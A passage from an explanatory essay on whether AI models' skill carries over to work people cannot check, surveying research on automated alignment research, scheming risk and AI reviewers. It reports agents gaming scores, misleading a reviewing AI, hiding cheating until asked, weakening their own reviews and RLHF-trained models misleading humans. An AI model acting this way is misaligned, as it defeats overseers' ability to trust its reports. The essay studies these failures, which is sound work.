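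In the worked example, a gap of this kind reduces and delays the problem. If users are cautious and hand over tasks only one-fortieth as long as the horizon, the error rate is about 2.4%, and no errors escape until the horizon passes 80 hours. But the tasks still get longer as the model improves, so errors eventually escape, in up to 2.4% of outputs, unless users stop lengthening their tasks.

People can also demand more reliability when more is at stake. A bank should accept fewer errors in its payment system than in a draft of its staff newsletter. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* notes that people usually check the outputs of current AI systems, especially where mistakes would do serious damage.

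Anthropic's February data partly support this. Anthropic studied tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software, in systems customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

But in the same data, people supervised more complex work less. They were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers suggest that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

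People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is sensible if users can tell when something is going wrong, but on hard-to-check work they may see no reason to interrupt.

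A model can reduce the risk by asking for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic's researchers caution that it may not be asking at the right moments.

It is also hard to demand high reliability on work that nobody can check, such as a strategy memo, because the user has no way of knowing whether the model meets the standard. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that a model gets at least 99% of one kind of task right needs to see it complete about 300 of them without an error. That may take an afternoon for short tasks with an automatic test. But if each task would take a skilled person 16 hours, the 300 tasks represent 4,800 hours of work, and every result needs a reviewer who would notice a mistake.

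### Whether people can refuse work they cannot check

Users could decline to hand over work they cannot check. In the worked example, a company that never gives the model more than two hours' work has no unnoticed errors at any horizon, and its error rate falls to about 3% at a horizon of 64 hours. However, it gives up the savings on longer tasks.

Those savings can be large. Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour, so a 16-hour task costs $1,600. A company with the 64-hour model pays $200 for a two-hour review instead. The reviewers reject 2.5% of the outputs, and a person does those tasks again, which adds an average of $40 per task. The company saves an average of $1,360 per task, ignoring the price of running the model. But 17.5% of the outputs contain an error that nobody notices. Handing over the work still saves money as long as a missed error costs the company less than about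 $7,800 on average.

A company that expects to lose $100,000 from a missed error would refuse to hand over the work, so high stakes do protect people when the company bears the loss. If the harm falls on customers or the public, handing over the work may be profitable even when the total cost is much higher. Competition adds pressure, since a rival that accepts the risk can charge less, and customers may not see any difference in quality.

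The Redwood Research post makes a similar prediction about AI in general. It argues that people limit their use of AI today mostly because AI isn't capable enough for heavier use to make sense. It predicts that people will run powerful AI systems autonomously and at massive scale, with much more freedom to act, because this will be very productive, leaving aside the risks of misalignment. The post is about systems that might work against their developers, but the same incentive applies to systems that only make mistakes. The post includes no usage data.

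OpenAI's researchers already use agents so much that checking all the work is difficult. According to Infobae, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours to a workday, that is more than 45 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing it would have 10 to 11 minutes for each hour of work, which is too little to read all of it closely. Much of the work may need no review, because it is a failed attempt or something that a program can test.

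People still keep some work for themselves. In Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left about 80% of the decisions about how to do it to the model. High-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced for OpenAI's researchers. Infobae reports that some of those researchers said agents lack "research taste" and turn out "AI slop" that people must review closely before building on it. For now, these researchers know about the problem and hold back some of the work that would be hardest to check. One of them had no confidence that people would stay better at coming up with ideas for long.

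OpenAI has also shown that a company can limit work with a model that worries it. In August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. The following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by enough to make up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly fell. OpenAI said that computing power stays valuable under new controls and moves to other uses.

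People may find it hardest to refuse to hand over harder tasks in safety research, where Wentworth's scenario takes place. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and says that such a system could also do safety and alignment research. Greenblatt expects that, by default, people will have to quickly hand over nearly all safety work to AI systems once the systems reach a certain level of capability. He says this would require AI to do very well on open-ended, conceptually confusing tasks that are hard to check, the kind he finds current models worst at.

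A laboratory could refuse to rely on safety research that it cannot check. It would then need people to do the work, at human speed, and would have to hold back its stronger models until they finished. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development of systems that it cannot adequately safeguard, and it paused some of its training after a security incident in July. But in that case the company already knew that something had gone wrong, and an unnoticed error in safety research would give it no such warning.

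## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check well

When nobody can check a piece of work, its quality depends entirely on whoever did it. A laboratory that relies on safety research it cannot check is assuming that a model's skill on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check. If it carries over fully, a model that almost never fails on programs with good tests will almost never fail on strategy memos. The Brazil memo should then be sound even though nobody can confirm it, and the laboratory in Wentworth's scenario should get a correct proposal. If the skill does not carry over, the memo may be poor however good the programs are.

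In the worked example of people handing over longer tasks, a model's chance of success depended only on the length of the task, which assumes that skill on checkable tasks carries over fully to tasks users can't check. Some errors went unnoticed, but never in more than 20% of outputs, the error rate users had accepted. Users learn how reliable a model is from the tasks they can check. If the model does worse on tasks they can't check, unnoticed errors can become much more common than users think they have accepted.

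Nobody can settle this question by direct measurement because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, measuring how well skill carries over to a task requires some way of judging performance on it. The arguments therefore rely on how training works, and the experiments use tasks that are hard but not impossible to check.

### Why Wentworth expects a gap

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a reader raised a natural objection. Laboratories would also test their AIs on problems that are easy to verify. If an AI writes papers that solve long-standing puzzles in physics or biology, and experiments confirm its surprising predictions, people will know that it can produce more than slop. Wentworth replied that he expects the same AI to produce real breakthroughs in those fields and slop in alignment. He gave three reasons:

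- Problems that are hard to verify differ systematically from problems that are easy to verify, so it should surprise nobody if skill fails to carry over between them.
- Where work is hard to verify, graders have predictable biases. Work that plays to those biases sometimes outscores work that is actually good, so reinforcement learning selects for it. Sycophancy is one result.
- Today's AIs already do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where verification is easiest, and they produce more slop as verification gets harder.

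The difference between the two classes of problem is a reason to expect some loss of skill, but we can't tell from it how large the loss will be. The argument about biased graders is stronger, because it explains how slop arises and predicts what it will look like. It applies most directly when developers train models on work that is hard to check. A developer could reduce the influence of the biases by training only on tasks with sound tests, but the model would then get no practice at the hard-to-check work.

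The pattern in current models is evidence, but it has other possible explanations. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and models have seen many of them. Success also varies widely among testable tasks, as OpenAI's figures for its own agents showed. Wentworth's own median guess is that strong AI is still about one breakthrough away, on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and he thinks it makes much less sense to extrapolate from current models to a different design.

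### Demski's cliff

In the discussion of *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski described how such a gap might look from outside. He imagined the tasks people might give an AI as a landscape, with easier tasks at the centre and harder ones further out. The AI can do the tasks in a patch in the middle, which grows over time. If its training method extrapolates badly, the patch ends in a cliff, where tasks the AI does almost perfectly lie next to tasks it cannot do at all. If the method extrapolates better, the patch ends in a gentle slope.

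Demski thinks cliffs, where an AI's skill drops suddenly, are dangerous because people often won't notice them. They test the AI on cases that are easy to test, find it extremely good and assume it is just as good on cases that are harder to test. The AI can make the same mistake about itself if it cannot detect its own blind spots. If its skill declined gradually instead, people would see errors become more frequent before they reached the tasks they could not check.

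He adds that most people are not experts in most fields. Someone who sees an AI fail in their own field may still trust it in a field they know less well.

Demski thinks the better way to separate what a sloppy AI will do well from what it will do badly is to distinguish short-term effects, which researchers can test quickly and use to train an AI, from long-term ones. He avoids saying that such an AI will be good at making AI more capable and bad at making it safe. By his division, a fix that makes today's model flatter its users less is on the short-term side, even though it is safety research.

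The commenter who had equated slop with weakness replied that the cliff cannot last, because a system that extrapolates badly would hardly count as superintelligent, so any route to superintelligence must pass through AI that extrapolates better. That may be right, but the failure in Wentworth's scenario happens before superintelligence. The AI that writes the flawed safety plan only has to be useful enough for people to rely on it.

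### Which research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, researchers track progress with a measurement. The standard example is how accurately a language model predicts internet text. In some alignment research, a team can likewise count how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests and then try to lower the count.

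In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as physics and biology, no single number is enough to judge the work. Researchers must judge whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean. But a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that later experiments can contradict, and other people can check the mathematics. He thinks humanity has a fairly strong record in such fields, and that much alignment research is normal science too because it consists of experiments on existing models.

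In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith gives philosophy, futurism and some political debates as examples. He thinks people make progress in these areas, but disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Alignment also includes conceptual research, such as theories of how an AI might turn dangerous and overall plans for preventing it. He worries most about this kind of research because he considers human judgment a weak check on it. Some of it becomes testable in time. Researchers could once only theorise about whether a model might deceive its trainers, but as models improved, they began to test this with experiments.

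Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, where people can judge the results, and use it to find out how far AIs can be trusted with other research. His plan therefore does not depend on skill carrying over by itself. He distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may still have good reasons to trust the professors who wrote it. Similarly, people could have good reasons to trust an AI's work if they knew how its behaviour generalises from work they can judge to work they cannot. Large numbers of automated researchers could study this generalisation, for example by examining models' internal workings.

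He is cautiously optimistic and thinks people can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He also found early 2025 models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. This suggests that some skill carries over to conceptual work, although his evidence is his own judgment in a field where he considers human judgment unreliable.

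### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Some work is hard to check because the check would be dangerous. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients directly tests whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

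Griffin thinks the trade-off between direct feedback and risk is fairly mild in work on making AI more useful. A developer could train an AI to make money in a simulated market, then in a real one, and then by raising the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and puts more at risk, but a reckless company could survive several failures and learn from them. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a good idea for improving a model eventually raises the model's scores.

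Alignment may have no test that is both safe and informative. The direct test is to build a superintelligence, which Wentworth's laboratory could not risk, and safe substitutes such as the approval of human reviewers may not track what matters. Griffin says the question depends on how much researchers can learn about far more capable models from experiments on today's, and on how abruptly models will change, and that people disagree about both. One reader replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models as companies release them more often. If that lasts, each model is a reasonable guide to the next, and researchers can see some failures while they are still small.

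### Whether failures show up later

A critic of Carlsmith's essay argued that people rarely have to judge work at the moment they receive it. Code that cheats on its tests does not work, and people find out. A company that hires a bad head of marketing notices the lack of new customers. On this view, bridges and alignment are exceptions, because their failures come late and are catastrophic.

The critic also described a way to train an AI on delayed results alone. The owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner then withdraws the money and waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for fraud before granting the reward. The owner doesn't need to understand anything the AI did. Carlsmith had already noted that such training would be slow and yield few examples. The critic answered that people went to the moon without having practised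 moon landings, so a capable enough AI should not need much training on long projects either. The critic is assuming that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones, at least in an AI that can pursue distant goals.

The objection is a good one for most commercial work, and it suggests that developers will gradually improve at tasks with a late but clear result. It applies less to the Brazil memo, because a bad outcome there may have many causes. The critic agrees that it doesn't apply to an AI that would take control from people if it could, because nobody could withhold the reward once it had taken control.

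Bowkis and colleagues similarly concede that science has progressed despite much bad individual judgment, because researchers who built on wrong ideas found that the ideas failed and revised them. They add that this correction works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence.

### Leike's case for making research measurable

Jan Leike is still optimistic, but in a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that he and his colleagues haven't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Their research on scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people could not judge unaided, focused on these tasks for a good part of 2025. They don't know why progress has been limited, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques have little to improve.

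Leike calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task too, but he doesn't think it has to wait for a general solution to such tasks. Researchers can make much of it measurable. For example, to measure how well a finished model behaves, Anthropic has one AI try to provoke it into misbehaving in invented scenarios and another AI grade the result. Where no measure exists, researchers could write detailed grading criteria, let an AI optimise for them, fix any flaws it exploited and repeat.

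One of his examples is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model using only the imperfect answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (best achievable score − weak model's score)

The best achievable score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best achievable score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

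Leike also sets a lower target than aligning a superintelligence. He wants a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust more than themselves. They could read and understand its work because alignment is their own field, and it could then work on the harder problem. If the model lacks research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, his team could collect training examples of good taste, let the model try many ideas and keep the interesting results, or have it repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He says decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his colleagues' time.

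That fraction may understate how much taste matters, because a poor choice of direction can waste all the work that follows. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* also doubted that PGR captures the problem it is meant to represent. Researchers can calculate it only because they have the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising an AI on questions beyond human ability.

### Pfau's objections

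Jacob Pfau, an AI Security Institute researcher and one of Bowkis's coauthors on the paper, replied under Leike's post. He thought Leike had focused on whether models could do fuzzy tasks well enough on average and had missed a problem with the structure of automated research.

Pfau's main concern was correlated error. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody independent to catch it. Leike shared this worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time while AI takes over more of the work, and to correct shared errors by changing the instructions they give the models, an approach that works for errors people can see.

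Pfau also argued that judgment can't be split into separate pieces for someone to inspect. A model that writes research code decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns deserve a mention. Long tasks that look crisp contain dozens of these decisions, too many for anyone to check. Leike replied that most of them don't matter much, but conceded that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan.

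Pfau's last concern was that carry-over may get worse over time. Models have learned to link checkable work to good judgment from human examples, such as the plain-language explanations mathematicians publish alongside their formal proofs. As models move beyond what people can do, there will be fewer human examples, and training will depend more on which outputs people happen to prefer. Leike answered that an AI at the level of human researchers does not need to go far beyond human examples, because his team can collect more of them from alignment researchers. He would leave the problem of going much further to the automated researcher.

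Pfau remained worried that a model producing many papers' worth of work in a week could learn to recognize promising research directions without being able to explain its judgments to anyone. People would then have to follow judgments they do not understand or give up much of the speed. Pfau and Leike disagree mainly about what comes after human-level research, and Leike himself says it is not clear how to get there.

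### The AI Security Institute's argument

Bowkis and colleagues built these concerns into a full argument in May 2026. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people judge whether its successor is safe. They assume that the first agent is not a schemer. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. At each stage, researchers must estimate how likely the next agent is to be a schemer. The estimate has to be accurate, and it has to show a low risk, before anyone should use the agent.
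2. Nobody can measure the danger directly, because that would mean putting the agent where it could do serious harm and watching. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much each one reveals.
3. They must then combine many results whose errors may have a common cause.
4. Human judgment is systematically flawed on both jobs, so the estimates will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AIs do the work.
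5. Such errors are harder to find in AI research than in human research.
6. In most fields, later results expose mistakes. Here, a company may discover a mistake only after it has released a misaligned AI.
7. Agents must therefore do these jobs reliably the first time, and training them on human approval cannot ensure that.

Step 5 rests partly on the idea that an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones. The paper imagines an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. AIs also produce more research than people can read closely, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

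Step 3 can cause failure even when every study is sound. The paper describes ten studies that each suggest the next agent is not a schemer but share a hidden assumption. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose researchers start out giving the agent a 50% chance of being a schemer. An honest agent passes each study's test 80% of the time and a schemer 40%, and this agent passes all ten. If the studies are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the agent is honest. Ten passes make the odds 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

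Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a schemer passes as often as an honest agent. The same ten results then leave a 9.2% chance of scheming, more than 90 times as high. A hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption could not lower the chance below 9.1%. Getting below that would require a direct test of the assumption or a study that does not depend on it.

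Bowkis and colleagues also address the hope that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will make models good at the rest. Supporters can point out that models already write well, although good writing has no exact test. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing, just as they can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, so models could learn it from human feedback without any carry-over from tasks that do have exact tests.

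Developers could train on a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about. For example, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn to predict their flawed results.

The paper presents no experiments, and its argument depends heavily on step 6. If successive agents differ only slightly, a mistake about one agent may show up as a minor failure that people can correct before the next. Leike expects the move to automated researchers to be gradual in this way. The paper also acknowledges that human research contains undetected errors, so a lab that refused AI help would still have to make the same judgments.

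### Results on measurable targets

Anthropic has tested Leike's approach on research problems where success can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one's answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

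The agents found these methods using data on which chat replies people prefer, and the gains became less reliable on less similar data. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another good one worked only on mathematics. When the team adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they adapted the method badly, and they did not try several obvious improvements.

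The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On the programming data, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and which groups were more often right. Wen and colleagues therefore did not let the agents develop methods on these two datasets, and used the datasets only to test whether methods from the chat data would transfer. They concluded that the hard part of such research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing measures that agents cannot game.

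*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and received a score. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

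To check whether the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues hid one extra test for each kind of misbehaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods the team chose for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the audits, in which an AI tries to make the model misbehave over several turns of conversation.

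The team also gave 28 researchers with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each score while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

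When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. They needed several different tests of the same fault to find methods that worked on a hidden test. This is encouraging for Leike's plan where researchers can build several good tests, but less so where they struggle to build one.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. The researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

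The team also warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study shows that a fix can carry over from one test to another test of the same fault, but not that the agents' research skill carries over to problems without tests. The team did not check whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. It also expects some failures to appear only after a model has worked for days, and agents cannot run hundreds of quick experiments on those.

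### Results on open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested research skill on tasks with no score to optimize. The study used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of computing credit for the model itself and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would a conference submission.

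The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half their model credit, although neither judged its paper good enough.

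This is the clearest evidence that the skill doesn't fully carry over. Opus 4.8 was also the model behind the agents that beat experienced researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues, but there it received a score after every attempt. Here it had to decide for itself which questions were worth pursuing and when an experiment had answered one. But the studies differ in other ways too. The earlier agents worked in teams, running quick experiments to reduce a known fault, while the later ones had to produce a new finding that would interest experts.

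The test also has limits. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the work. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review. But scores of 1 and 2 are far below the borderline, and a second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures. The team plans to repeat the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

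The agents failed differently from the AI in Wentworth's scenario. Their papers did not fool the experts, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In the terms of Bowkis and colleagues, they recognisably failed to find a solution rather than making a convincing error. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Someone without that experience would have found the papers much harder to judge, especially as both reviewers complained that the writing was nearly impenetrable.

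Over fifteen rounds, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may currently be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use its judgments to train AI to do better research, which would narrow the gap between its performance on checkable and uncheckable work. But both papers the AI reviewers judged were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

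## Whether checking keeps pace with the work being checked

Demski judged models' proofs by reading them, and finding the holes took him longer with each newer model. In a footnote to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he mentions a colleague's prediction that a later OpenAI model, o3-pro, would still write subtly flawed proofs, but that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to notice the flaws.

If stronger models' errors are generally harder to find, a company that upgrades its models without improving its checking will catch a smaller share of their errors. The worked example of people handing over longer tasks left out this effect.

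### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to find

The worry predates Demski's post. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided answering. The larger and more heavily trained ones gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions.

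Training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to catch without making the model better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after this training. The model did not get better at the tasks, but wrong approvals rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems.

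Those models are now several generations old. A newer comparison, *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI agents that operate Android phones. Six agents each attempted 112 tasks, and people reviewed all 672 attempts step by step to mark where each agent first went wrong. One error was a timer set to 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. The team then built an automatic checker from Google's Gemini Flash 3.0. It read the screenshots in batches of ten, proposed errors and rechecked each one.

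The checker found between 37.8% and 70.1% of the marked errors, depending on which agent had made them. The table shows this share, the checker's recall, beside each agent's success rate on the benchmark's tasks. The last column multiplies the agent's failure rate by the share of errors the checker missed.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Errors the checker found | Rough number of unnoticed failures per 100 tasks |
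|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% | 70% | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 44% | 48% | 29 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 49% | 44% | 29 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 52% | 42% | 28 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 65% | 57% | 15 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 66% | 38% | 21 |

Lim and colleagues attribute the pattern to weaker agents making blunter errors, which are easier to detect. The strongest agent failed less than half as often as the weakest, yet about 21 failures in every 100 tasks would go unnoticed with either. The strongest agent is still the better choice because it does more correct work. If the checker never rejected correct work, undetected errors would make up about 25% of the strongest agent's accepted outputs, compared with about 43% of the weakest agent's. But this comparison uses a fixed set of tasks, and a user who gave the strongest agent harder ones could lose the gain.

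This is thin evidence for a trend. GUI-Owl-32B doesn't fit it, and the order of the middle agents changes in the paper's other set of test runs. There was only one checker, and the team tuned it to avoid false accusations even though that meant missing errors. The last column also assumes that recall on first errors applies to failed tasks, although agents sometimes recover from a first error. None of the six agents is nearly as capable as the strongest models of late 2026. Together with the two older studies, the result makes it seem less likely that Demski's experience is peculiar to mathematics, but nobody has shown how quickly errors become harder to find as models improve.

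### AI reviewers

The obvious response is to let the checker improve along with the model, by having AI check AI. Greenblatt did this with the Claude models whose unfinished work he described. He writes in his Redwood Research post that a separate copy of the model gives a reasonable picture in fairly straightforward cases, if he tells it to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups. But he kept running into four problems:

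- When the working model started the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much less serious review.
- Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the work had succeeded when it had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings could have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.
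- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it, and what kind to look for.

In one case, several copies of a model worked in parallel to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another copy to merge their approaches. One approach had scored high through blatant cheating. The merging copy reported this immediately when he asked, but it had not mentioned it before, so he wasted time having it combine and tune the results.

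He had more success with a planning agent that splits the work into smaller tasks, reviews what comes back and adds a new task for anything missing. Handing the remaining work to a new copy with an unused context window also helped. But the worker's misleading reports still fooled his reviewers to some extent.

Neither Greenblatt nor Kirgis and colleagues could measure how reliable their AI reviewers were. Studies with known errors avoid that problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small, freely downloadable models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged, in a new conversation, whether the answer was right. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Counting the right answers they rejected as well, their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

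The team then gave every model wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each one's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

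Hiding the first answer did not help much. Models that solved the same problem again without seeing their earlier wrong answer gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Repeated revision also helped little. Over five rounds of revising its answers using its own feedback, a model corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and ended up approving wrong final answers for 66.9% to 96.0% of them.

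Jin and colleagues found a partial fix. The model first works out what visible detail would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A new copy of the model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the first answer stands only if the observation supports it. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points on average, compared with the best method that only hid the answer. An earlier trial of the idea withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the correct ones.

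Medical images are especially hard to check. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure doesn't indicate how well models check text or programs. The finding about a model's own errors is more likely to apply elsewhere, because a model that didn't know enough to answer a question usually doesn't know enough to check its answer.

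Reviewing research papers is closer to the work in Wentworth's scenario. Alharbi (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, 2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a major AI conference. In one kind of error, the abstract gave a method's speedup as 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25 times. Each paper still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could have found them. Two AI models wrote reviews of the altered papers and caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding a sentence that told them to cross-check the claims raised this to 22.2%.

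Both models also missed every case in which a paper's text reversed the direction of a trend. When given the papers' figures as well as the text, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway, which is a sloppy error by the checker. On unaltered papers, the models' average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, even for a group that human reviewers had given 3.4.

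Both models are far behind the best systems of 2026. One of them also judged whether the reviews had caught the errors, although its judgments matched a human check in 92.1% of sampled cases. Alharbi did not ask people to find the same errors, so the result doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better.

Newer models do well when the question is narrow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models either a long AI-written research report or the full record of a programming agent's actions, which averaged 49,400 tokens. They then asked whether the work met one specific requirement. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%.

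| Judge | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, against the final agreed labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the reports and GPT-5.4 on the programming records, were about as reliable as the people. But if a piece of work has 20 requirements, a judge that is right 94.7% of the time on each one gets all 20 right only about a third of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several judgments helped, though each extra vote helped less than the one before.

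They also removed about 6% of the original requirements because these were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to verify from the evidence available. That was necessary for a fair test, but it left out the parts of the work that are hard to define or check. A reviewer could have a model confirm that every market survey cited in the Brazil memo exists and that the costs add up, but nobody could write a similar requirement for whether the company should go to Brazil.

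Greenblatt's reviewers and Alharbi's both did better when told what to look for, which helps catch known kinds of errors. But a sloppy error in safety research may be of a kind nobody has thought to look for, and Alharbi's models missed nearly nine in ten errors when given only an ordinary request for a review.

### Different models checking each other

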